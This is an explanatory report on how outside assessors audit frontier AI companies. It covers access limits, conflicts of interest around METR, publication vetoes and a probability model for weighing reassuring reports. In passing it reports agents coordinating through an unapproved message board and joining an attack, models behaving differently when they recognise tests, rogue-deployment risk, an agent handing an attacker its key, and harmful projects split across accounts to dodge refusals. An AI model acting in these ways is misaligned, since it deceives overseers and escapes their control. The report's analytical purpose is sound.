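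In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that assessors should be able to see inside models. With the weights, an assessor can search for successful attacks more efficiently, study the internal activity behind an answer, and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, found that outsiders' access to internals was still highly limited. As a partial step forward, they describe how outside reviewers criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for its gpt-oss model, which dealt with retraining the model to increase its dangerous abilities. Such criticism is useful, but it gives less assurance than running an experiment independently.

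### What records and staff can show

An assessor needs company records and interviews to learn who uses a model, with which tools, and what has gone wrong. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, investigating an attack by AI agents. It could reconstruct how the agents had coordinated, which a test of the finished model would not have revealed. Records can also mislead, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

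An assessor's conclusions also depend on how much time it has and how much it can sample. On the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, an assessor with a few weeks and a selection of documents takes the company's statements largely at face value. With several months, interviews across departments and the chance to repeat some internal tests, it could catch cherry-picked results or staff who ignore the official policy. It could still miss an undisclosed training run or a determined effort to conceal something. Catching most concealment would take years of continuous access to everything relevant, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult at present.

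### Mistaking a part for the whole

An assessment can be right about what it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

An assessor may judge a company by its safest system. AI companies run many versions of their models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, a favourable test of Anthropic's public product would not have covered its contractor platforms, which ran without biological filters for eleven months.

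The system may also change after the test. Suppose an assessor finds a model safe as a customer-service assistant, and a month later the company lets it browse the web and send emails. The weights are the same, but the model can now do harm that the assessor had no reason to test for. Smaller changes matter too, such as a looser filter or a rule that sends some users to a different model. Companies often make such changes without letting outsiders test again.

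Tests of single requests or single agents may miss dangers that arise only in combination. Someone can break a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, so that none of the requests is one the model should refuse. Academic researchers demonstrated this method before investigators found people using it. Agents can create the same problem without a human planning it. In the OpenAI incident, as noze describes it, about 1,200 agents were each meant to work in isolation, but they sent one another over 70,000 messages through a board that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent alone would have been a poor way to predict what they did as a group.

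When a company's public interface is well defended, assessors can also overlook weaker security elsewhere. *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) describes reports that an unauthorised group may have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Testing the company's public products would not have shown how well it protected the partners' access. It would be worse if someone stole a model's weights, because the thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

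### What assessors usually get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to the end of 2025 and found that assessors rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained and deployed a model. Companies that shared the chain of thought sometimes provided only a fixed set of examples. Companies also often declined to promise that they would not train on the assessor's questions, and such training could spoil the questions for later use.

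Even ordinary testing was unreliable because some companies set very low query limits, changed the model in the middle of an evaluation, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Assessors may therefore not know which model produced their results.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence from mid-2026 suggests that outside assessors have gained deeper access in some respects, but the companies reported this evidence themselves, in system cards and survey answers.

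| Company and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access listed | When outsiders finished testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only version, with reasoning for assessors who need it | After broad internal use had begun |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two to three weeks | Model with safety filters off | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not specified | Unreleased version with full reasoning | Not specified |
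| Meta, Muse Spark | Not specified | Helpful-only version | Before broad internal use |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. None of the companies in the table listed access to weights or internal activity. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely while outsiders were still testing it, so any harm the model could do inside the company might have happened before the tests were complete.

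Testing periods have not clearly become longer. In the previous edition of its report, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Google DeepMind had given outsiders three to five weeks of access at most, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the model's release. By comparison, aviation certification takes months. Short tests are more likely to find behaviour that appears readily than abilities that emerge only with the right tools and instructions, which take time to work out, so they tend to make a model look safer than it is.

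### Tests that the model recognises

An assessor who sees only a model's answers cannot easily tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test, and longer tests would not solve this problem.

Deeper access helps assessors check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it changed key features of the test environment to see how they affected the results. For Claude Opus 4.7, it could also compare the model with and without reasoning, and read the reasoning in full. An assessor with access to a model's internals could also try to suppress the signals that accompany its recognition of a test. The Future of Life Institute lists a "realism-steering deception check" among Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.7, but lists no outside body as having done the same.

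Records of ordinary use are another source of evidence, since a model doing real work has fewer cues that it is being tested. Normally only the company has these records, so they are among the most useful things it could share with outside assessors, but privacy also makes them among the hardest to share.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Unreleased models, training methods and launch dates are valuable to competitors, and an assessor that works for several companies could pass information from one to another, even unintentionally. Its staff may later take jobs at a rival, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Export controls can restrict what foreign staff may see, and privacy law can prevent a company from sharing users' conversations. Some information is hazardous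 in itself, such as a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Giving assessors access also takes money and staff time. The company may have to prepare special versions of a model, reserve computing power and answer questions while its engineers are trying to finish a product. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more.

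Companies also have to trust the assessor's security. METR (2026) described two incidents that it considered near misses. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server that was meant to require a login. The researcher had written the software with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free model credits that the developer had given METR. METR was so used to heavy usage and strange error messages that it didn't notice for some time. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

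The May incident came closer to exposing companies' secrets. Attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, where some data from sensitive models had been stored by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

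METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Its account has the usual weaknesses of a self-assessment, although a security firm hired by METR checked its findings about the March incident.

Testing can also put people outside both organisations at risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests after reaching the internet through an outside company's test environment. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, which is the kind of access assessors ask for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment. When one of Meta's models hacked another company, a Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison (2026) similarly blamed a misconfiguration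 by Irregular, an independent testing firm. Meta had an interest in blaming its contractor, but the risk to outsiders is the same whoever made the mistake.

These cases justify demanding good security from assessors, but they are a weaker argument for refusing access. AI companies have had secrets stolen too, and other businesses routinely show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Secure technical environments may also let assessors run tests without taking sensitive data away. Some restrictions have reasons other than secrecy. A low limit on queries protects few secrets but saves the company computing power, and a short testing period avoids delaying a launch.

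### Researchers without an invitation

Some tests work best when the company doesn't know about them. To find out whether a company would notice someone spreading a harmful project over several accounts, a researcher has to look like an ordinary customer, because special access would spoil the result. But such research often breaks the company's terms of use, so the researcher risks losing the accounts or facing a legal claim.

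A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who do research or auditing in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want both governments and AI companies to introduce safe harbours, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody would be responsible if the research caused harm. As a related protection, a company that found a violation through an audit, reported it promptly and corrected it could receive a lower penalty.

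Some companies already pay outsiders to report flaws, but these bug bounties meet only part of the need. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta offers legal protection to researchers who follow its rules, but its programme for Meta AI covers only privacy and security problems. xAI's programme excludes the behaviour of its models. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first method that reliably bypassed GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for comparable discoveries. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, though Anthropic's allows them to disclose that the programme exists and that they took part.

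## What makes an outside assessor independent?

An assessor invited in by a company sees more than a researcher who tests the product without permission, but it depends on the company for future access. Companies usually grant this access voluntarily, so a company that dislikes one assessment can refuse to allow another. An assessor that hopes to study the next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

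METR has described this pressure in its own work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR then judged whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

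METR said in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a buyer choosing between suppliers would have wanted those comparisons.

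An assessor can depend on a company in several ways, and each could distort a different part of its work.

### Fees, credits and shares

A company that pays an assessor can stop hiring it after a bad result. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.

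Such rules stop a company from buying a particular conclusion, but the company can still choose a more agreeable assessor next time. An assessor who wants repeat business may therefore settle close calls in the client's favour. Readers can check whether a report names who paid for it, and whether the assessor has ever published unfavourable findings about a paying client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

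METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free. It does not count this as compensation, though OpenAI lists such credits as a form of compensation. The theft of METR's access key in March 2026 showed that the credits are valuable. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation is not independent if it refuses cash but takes millions of dollars' worth of the companies' main product.

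Some free use of a company's models is hard to avoid, because an assessor who paid full price would be giving money to the company it was assessing. But METR also uses its free credits for its own research and engineering. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that several companies provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating their models. The credits are therefore a general subsidy, and METR would be worse off if a company withdrew them. Readers can't tell how large the subsidy is, because METR describes its free tokens only as "significant".

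Someone who owns shares in a company gains if an assessment makes the company look good, so Apollo keeps staff with a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of it. METR has become stricter about taking money from employees of AI companies, who often own shares in their employer. Barnes once described METR as open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Published rules like these help readers judge conflicts of interest among staff and direct donors, but shares held by the people who fund a donor are harder to trace.

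### Control of scope and timing

Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The public rarely sees the contracts between developers and assessors. Even if every sentence in a report is accurate, the company could have steered the assessor towards questions it expected to do well on.

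An assessor may also narrow the scope of its own assessment because it lacks enough information. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it did not assess the model's alignment. It also left out most of the risk that the model would sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much closer collaboration with the company.

The same evaluation relied on several assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI told METR that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR listed these assurances, said it had not independently verified them, and assumed they were true. Its finding of low risk therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty, and the list shows readers which assurances it relied on. If a report has no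 such list, it helps to check who chose the questions and which facts came only from the company.

Timing affects whether an assessment can change anything. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, mentions an interim report on GPT-5 that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later, which left little time to act on a serious finding. Readers can often spot this problem by comparing an assessment's dates with the release date.

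### Permission to publish

A company with a veto over publication could soften an assessor's wording, delay a report or suppress it. Suppression is the hardest to detect because readers see only the reports that a company approved.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. One treats the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, and requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing. A looser contract, for researchers, lets them publish results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology without approval. Most of their confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets.

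OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is a broader review than the one in METR's informal understanding about GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could matter because a company that disputes a finding's accuracy may really be objecting to the conclusion.

METR's own terms have varied from one project to the next:

| METR's work | The company's power over publication |
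|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings outside the companies |
| Evaluation of GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and METR made redactions |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | No company could veto the public report, but each could withhold its own non-public information or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it |
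| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post |

METR later said that its 2023 tests should not be considered audits. They were informal pilots in which METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that the tests would affect the companies' decisions.

METR published a note on independence with its GPT-5 report, and Sato later listed what METR had redacted: details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust him on that, but they know what kind of material is missing. Some of it was important, since METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its results were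 not misleading.

OpenAI took part in the 2026 pilot without a veto over the public report, but a few months later it required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol post. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each assessment, even if they trust the assessor. The pilot also let companies leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew before the report on the other four was published.

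METR (2026) classifies some information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies as confidential. When METR works on an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which company developed it. These restrictions are sensible for security, but they mean that outsiders cannot always tell which companies METR currently depends on for access.

### Former colleagues and friends

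Some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news report *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, from El Destape. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

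Personal and professional ties between assessors and AI developers can be useful, because someone who has trained advanced models knows what to ask for and which answers sound wrong. They can also make an assessor too trusting, since it is harder to accuse a friend of carelessness than a stranger, and easier to accept a friend's explanation of an ambiguous log. People from the same circle may also worry about the same risks and overlook the same ones. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company one day has a further reason to soften criticism.

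Readers can usually check the past jobs of an assessor's staff in their biographies, but they can rarely learn of friendships or romantic relationships unless the assessor discloses them. Apollo's published conflict rules cover money and misrepresentation but not personal ties. A reader can ask whether an assessor removes people from an evaluation for personal as well as financial reasons.

### The criticism of METR in 2026

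METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic became a public controversy in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "such as METR" lasting access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties. A post by the writer Kevin Bass, who called for a congressional investigation, drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos had not verified his claims.

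The critics mixed checkable facts with guesses about motives. The main personal link between Anthropic and METR is Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. He used to run Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began before becoming a separate organisation in 2023. According to Gyges, several prominent METR employees also previously held senior roles at Coefficient.

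The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) adds that Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, once shared a house with Dario Amodei. This link may matter less today. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, Christiano declined to advise the separate organisation or join its board because of his new job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

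The financial link is less direct. Coefficient's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic and moved a stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and he did not benefit from them personally. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

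The critics go beyond the evidence when they infer a purpose from these links. Bass alleges that money from Anthropic shares supports METR and that METR's reviews are curiously positive. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR but admits having no proof. The Blaze lists acquaintances and then raises the possibility of "fraud, and corruption," but it identifies no finding that METR changed. The figures can also mislead. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, which assumes that METR would raise the same amount again.

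Protos and The Blaze quote no reply from METR to these allegations. The closest thing to a reply is METR's published policy of trying to reduce conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain in its assessments of companies. Protos also quotes METR's aim of being "supported by broad and independent funders". METR had acknowledged the social ties and the shared workplace before Gyges criticised them.

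Gyges's better argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks a similar rule would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore weak, however careful METR's staff are.

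Readers can't tell from METR's published reviews how much the ties affect its work. METR has objected to parts of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage while accepting the overall conclusion, but an honest reviewer and an overly lenient one might both do that. METR's measurements are easier to trust than its close judgement calls, because it usually explains how it made the measurements and other people can test the public models. When METR decides a close call in Anthropic's favour based on private evidence, readers have more reason to want a second opinion from someone without the same ties.

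### Other assessors and their conflicts

Government institutes don't need fees from AI companies, but politicians control their budgets and priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with rules that he said had held innovators back. A government may also want its own country's companies to do well. Later that year CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, a finding that may be right but also suited the American government.

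A reader can compare what an institute tested before and after a change of policy, and check whether it is as strict with domestic companies as with foreign ones. Government institutes have also relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, so they have some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with them. The European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance, and the UK institute supports METR, so favourable reports from METR and the UK institute are not completely independent opinions.

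Commercial assessors have the clearest conflict of interest, because the companies they assess are their customers. A financial auditor with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm, but few companies build the most capable AI models, so each client is hard to replace. Firms that sell assessments also benefit when people believe assessments are necessary. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more auditing, include staff of Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which could gain work if the proposal were adopted. This is relevant when judging how much auditing they recommend, though it is no reason to dismiss their proposal.

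Rival companies have the skills to test each other's models and a reason to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes.

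A company testing a rival's models has an advantage if it chooses the tests, because it has probably already used them to improve its own models. It may also soften its criticism, since the rival is writing a report about it at the same time and neither wants to make the whole industry look dangerous. The most believable results are those that favour the competitor, such as Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3. Disputes can also arise between rivals. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, although it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

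Academics are usually paid by someone other than an AI company, and they can publish tests of public models without permission. But they may need free credits from AI companies to run large experiments, and those companies are attractive future employers for them and their students. These pressures are more likely to affect which questions academics study than what they report, because a researcher can choose a topic that won't annoy anyone. Readers can check a paper's funding statement and where its authors worked next.

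Grants can also create indirect ties, especially when a few donors fund much of a field. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, makes its funding easy to check. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That link to Coefficient is much more direct than the one critics traced from Coefficient through RAND to METR, but Epoch discloses it on its own site. METR's page lists many of its supporters without the amounts they gave.

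## How should a reader weigh an informed source against an independent one?

Readers may never hear of a serious problem because the assessor missed it, or because the assessor found it but the finding was never made public. Outsiders with little access are more likely to miss problems, while companies have more reason to keep quiet about them. A short calculation lets readers compare these two weaknesses.

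### A model with two numbers

Let d be the chance that an assessor notices a serious problem if there is one. Let s be the chance that a noticed problem does not reach the reader, for example because the assessor softened the wording or the company redacted the passage. Readers learn of the problem only if the assessor notices it and the finding gets through, which has a probability of d(1 − s). A reassuring report therefore appears despite a problem with probability

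1 − d(1 − s).

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious problem, so a reader starts with a 20% chance that any one of them does. Safe systems always get reassuring reports. A company with d = 0.9 and s = 0.5 would notice 180 of the 200 problems and report 90 of those 180. The other 110 faulty systems would get reassuring reports, along with the 800 safe ones. After reading such a report, the reader should put the chance of a serious problem at 110 in 910, or about 12%.

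| Assessor (illustrative) | d | s | Chance of a reassuring report despite a problem | Chance of a problem after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 12% |
| Outsider with little access | 0.4 | 0.05 | 62% | 13% |
| Outsider with deep access | 0.8 | 0.2 | 36% | 8% |

The company's report is slightly more informative than that of the outsider with little access, but small changes reverse the order. If the company's s rose above about 0.58, the outsider's report would be more informative. At s = 0.7, the company's reassurance would lower the chance of a problem only to 15%. If the outsider got enough access to notice 60% of problems, its reassurance would lower the chance to 10%. But an outsider that lost independence in exchange for deep access (d = 0.8) would be less informative than the one with little access if more than about 52% of the problems it noticed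 never reached readers.

The starting probability affects the results but not the ranking of the three reports. A reader who initially put the probability of a serious problem at 50% would lower it to 35% after reading the company's report, 38% after the report by the outsider with little access, and 26% after the report by the outsider with deep access.

Because the model multiplies d by 1 − s, improving an assessor's weaker side helps most. Perfect candour would hardly improve the report of the outsider with little access, leaving a 13% chance of a problem, but it would cut the chance to about 2% for the company's report. Readers should therefore ask mainly whether the company would have disclosed a bad result when reading its report, and what the outsider could see when reading an outsider's.

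How likely a source is to notice a problem and how likely it is to report it candidly both depend on the problem. An outsider testing a public product might easily notice that it summarises patient records badly, but would have almost no chance of noticing that a model had sabotaged code inside the company. The company would probably have a better chance of noticing either problem, but it would have a stronger motive to play down the sabotage than the bad summaries.

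### Two reassuring reports

A reader can combine reassuring reports from the company and the outsider with little access. If the two sources' errors are independent, a faulty system has a 34% chance of getting reassuring reports from both (0.55 × 0.62), and the chance that a system with two such reports is faulty falls to about 8%. The two flawed sources would then be as useful together as one outsider with deep access.

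An outsider's report adds less if the outsider relied on evidence that the company selected, as some real reviewers have. Suppose that whenever the company's report hides a problem, the outsider has a 50% chance of repeating the company's conclusion and otherwise judges for itself. The two reports together would then leave a 10% chance of a problem. If the outsider always repeated the conclusion, the chance would be 12%, the same as with the company's report alone.

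An outside reviewer who sees only the company's evidence can still catch bad reasoning, so the review is useful to a reader who mainly worries that the argument is weak. It is much less useful to a reader who worries that the evidence omits an incident.

Two assessors can also make the same mistake without relying on the same documents. A model that detects when it is being tested may behave well for both, and two teams trained in the same methods may overlook the same danger. Their mistakes are more likely to differ if the outsider chooses its own tests and collects its own data.

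### Why an admission deserves more weight

In the model, an admission proves that a system has a serious problem, because safe systems never get bad reports. Real assessors sometimes raise false alarms, but a company has little reason to publish one, and staff who get an alarming result will usually look for a mistake first. Suppose the company wrongly reports a serious problem in 1% of safe systems. Among the 1,000 systems, it would then report 90 real problems and 8 false ones. An admission would raise the chance of a problem from 20% to 92%, while a reassurance would lower it only to 12%.

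Criticism deserves less weight when it comes from an assessor that gains attention by finding faults. If the outsider with little access wrongly flagged 5% of safe systems, it would report 76 real problems and 40 false ones. Its warning would then raise the chance of a problem to 66%, which is still a good reason to investigate.

An admission can also make the company's later reassurances somewhat more believable. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be candid, with s = 0.2, or secretive, with s = 0.8. If it admits a serious problem that it could have hidden, the probability that it is candid rises to 80%. Its next reassuring report, about a different system, would then lower the chance of a problem from 20% to about 9%, compared with about 12% without the admission. This adjustment isn't justified if the problem was about to come out anyway or was so minor that even a secretive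 company would have disclosed it.

### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a company publishes neither a reassurance nor an admission. In 1981, two economists each published a similar argument for treating such silence as bad news.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may withhold information but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and therefore discloses the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whom the buyer will never deal with again.

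*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. If a company ran 50 comparable safety tests and described ten, a reader following this rule would assume that the other 40 went no better than the worst of the ten.

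These arguments hold only under demanding conditions. Grossman assumes that sellers can disclose at no cost and that buyers can cheaply check a claim after the purchase. Milgrom's main result requires buyers to be able to detect concealment, which means checking even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dranove and Jin's 2010 review of later research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, lists eight assumptions behind the theory, including a single scale of quality, sellers who fully know their own product, and buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence.

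### Why silence about AI safety is harder to read

AI safety does not meet most of these conditions. A model may refuse to help with weapons and still give dangerous medical advice, so safety can't be measured on a single scale the way apples can be counted. Companies don't fully understand their own models, and readers often can't check a claim even after using the product.

Disclosure also has risks. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats to prevent misuse. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer from legal or reputational harm if it disclosed a risk before it had a remedy. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's openness about the behaviour of Claude Opus 4 could make other companies less forthcoming, to avoid the same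 backlash.

Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure is costly, only sellers with good enough results find it worthwhile. A silent company may therefore have mediocre results rather than terrible ones. A whole industry may also stay silent if the facts would put customers off all its products. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI companies could have the same motive if a finding about one model would make people distrust them all.

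The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that AI companies might keep even effective safety methods private, to gain a reputation as the only safe developer or an advantage if laws become stricter. The post does not establish how often companies act on these possible motives.

Many readers also trust silent sellers too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it to others when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI systems get little feedback about rare, severe risks, so they may make the same mistake for a long time.

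Evidence from the industry fits these objections better than it fits full disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a study that found AI companies withholding key information. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 company filings about AI to the US securities regulator and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news.

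### When readers cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

The example of 1,000 systems shows how much this weakens the case against a company that publishes nothing. Suppose a test always reveals a serious problem, and companies publish all good results and no bad ones. If readers know that every company ran the test, they can tell that the 200 systems without published results are faulty. If only 80% of companies ran it, the unpublished group also includes 160 safe systems that nobody tested, and the chance that a system in that group is faulty drops to 56%. If half ran it, the chance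 drops to 33%. A company with a bad result therefore benefits when readers are unsure whether it ran the test.

Inconclusive tests can also make it easier for an informed source to hide a bad result. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller announces that a product is good but stays silent if they know it is bad. Buyers can't tell that silence from an inconclusive result, so they overestimate the bad product.

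Google created this kind of doubt in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, it was unclear during those weeks whether Google had done any safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and, Fortune reports, said the model was not "frontier" and did not need one. That may have been a fair judgement, but readers could not tell from the missing card whether OpenAI had found a problem.

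A company can reduce the doubt without publishing dangerous details. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold material should register the restriction and the reason for it, then release the material when the risk falls. Vetted outsiders could see it sooner. The paper compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. Registration would be most informative if the company registered each test before it knew the result, because it could not later pretend that a failed test had never happened.

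Pressure to disclose can also lead a company to search less hard for problems. Dranove and Jin warn that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. In the model, if a rule cut a company's s from 0.5 to 0.1 but the company responded by testing less and its d fell from 0.9 to 0.5, readers would still hear about only 45% of serious problems.

Longer documents do not necessarily solve this. Grossman warned that broad disclosure laws can lead sellers to publish so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related worry, "safetywashing", in which organisations look safer by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics, but do not improve safety.

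### Claims that nobody can check

Much of a risk report consists of judgements such as "low risk", which a reader cannot verify directly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study what an informed sender can convey when the receiver knows that their interests differ. Under the paper's assumptions, the sender reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. The range can be narrower, and the message more useful, when their interests are closer.

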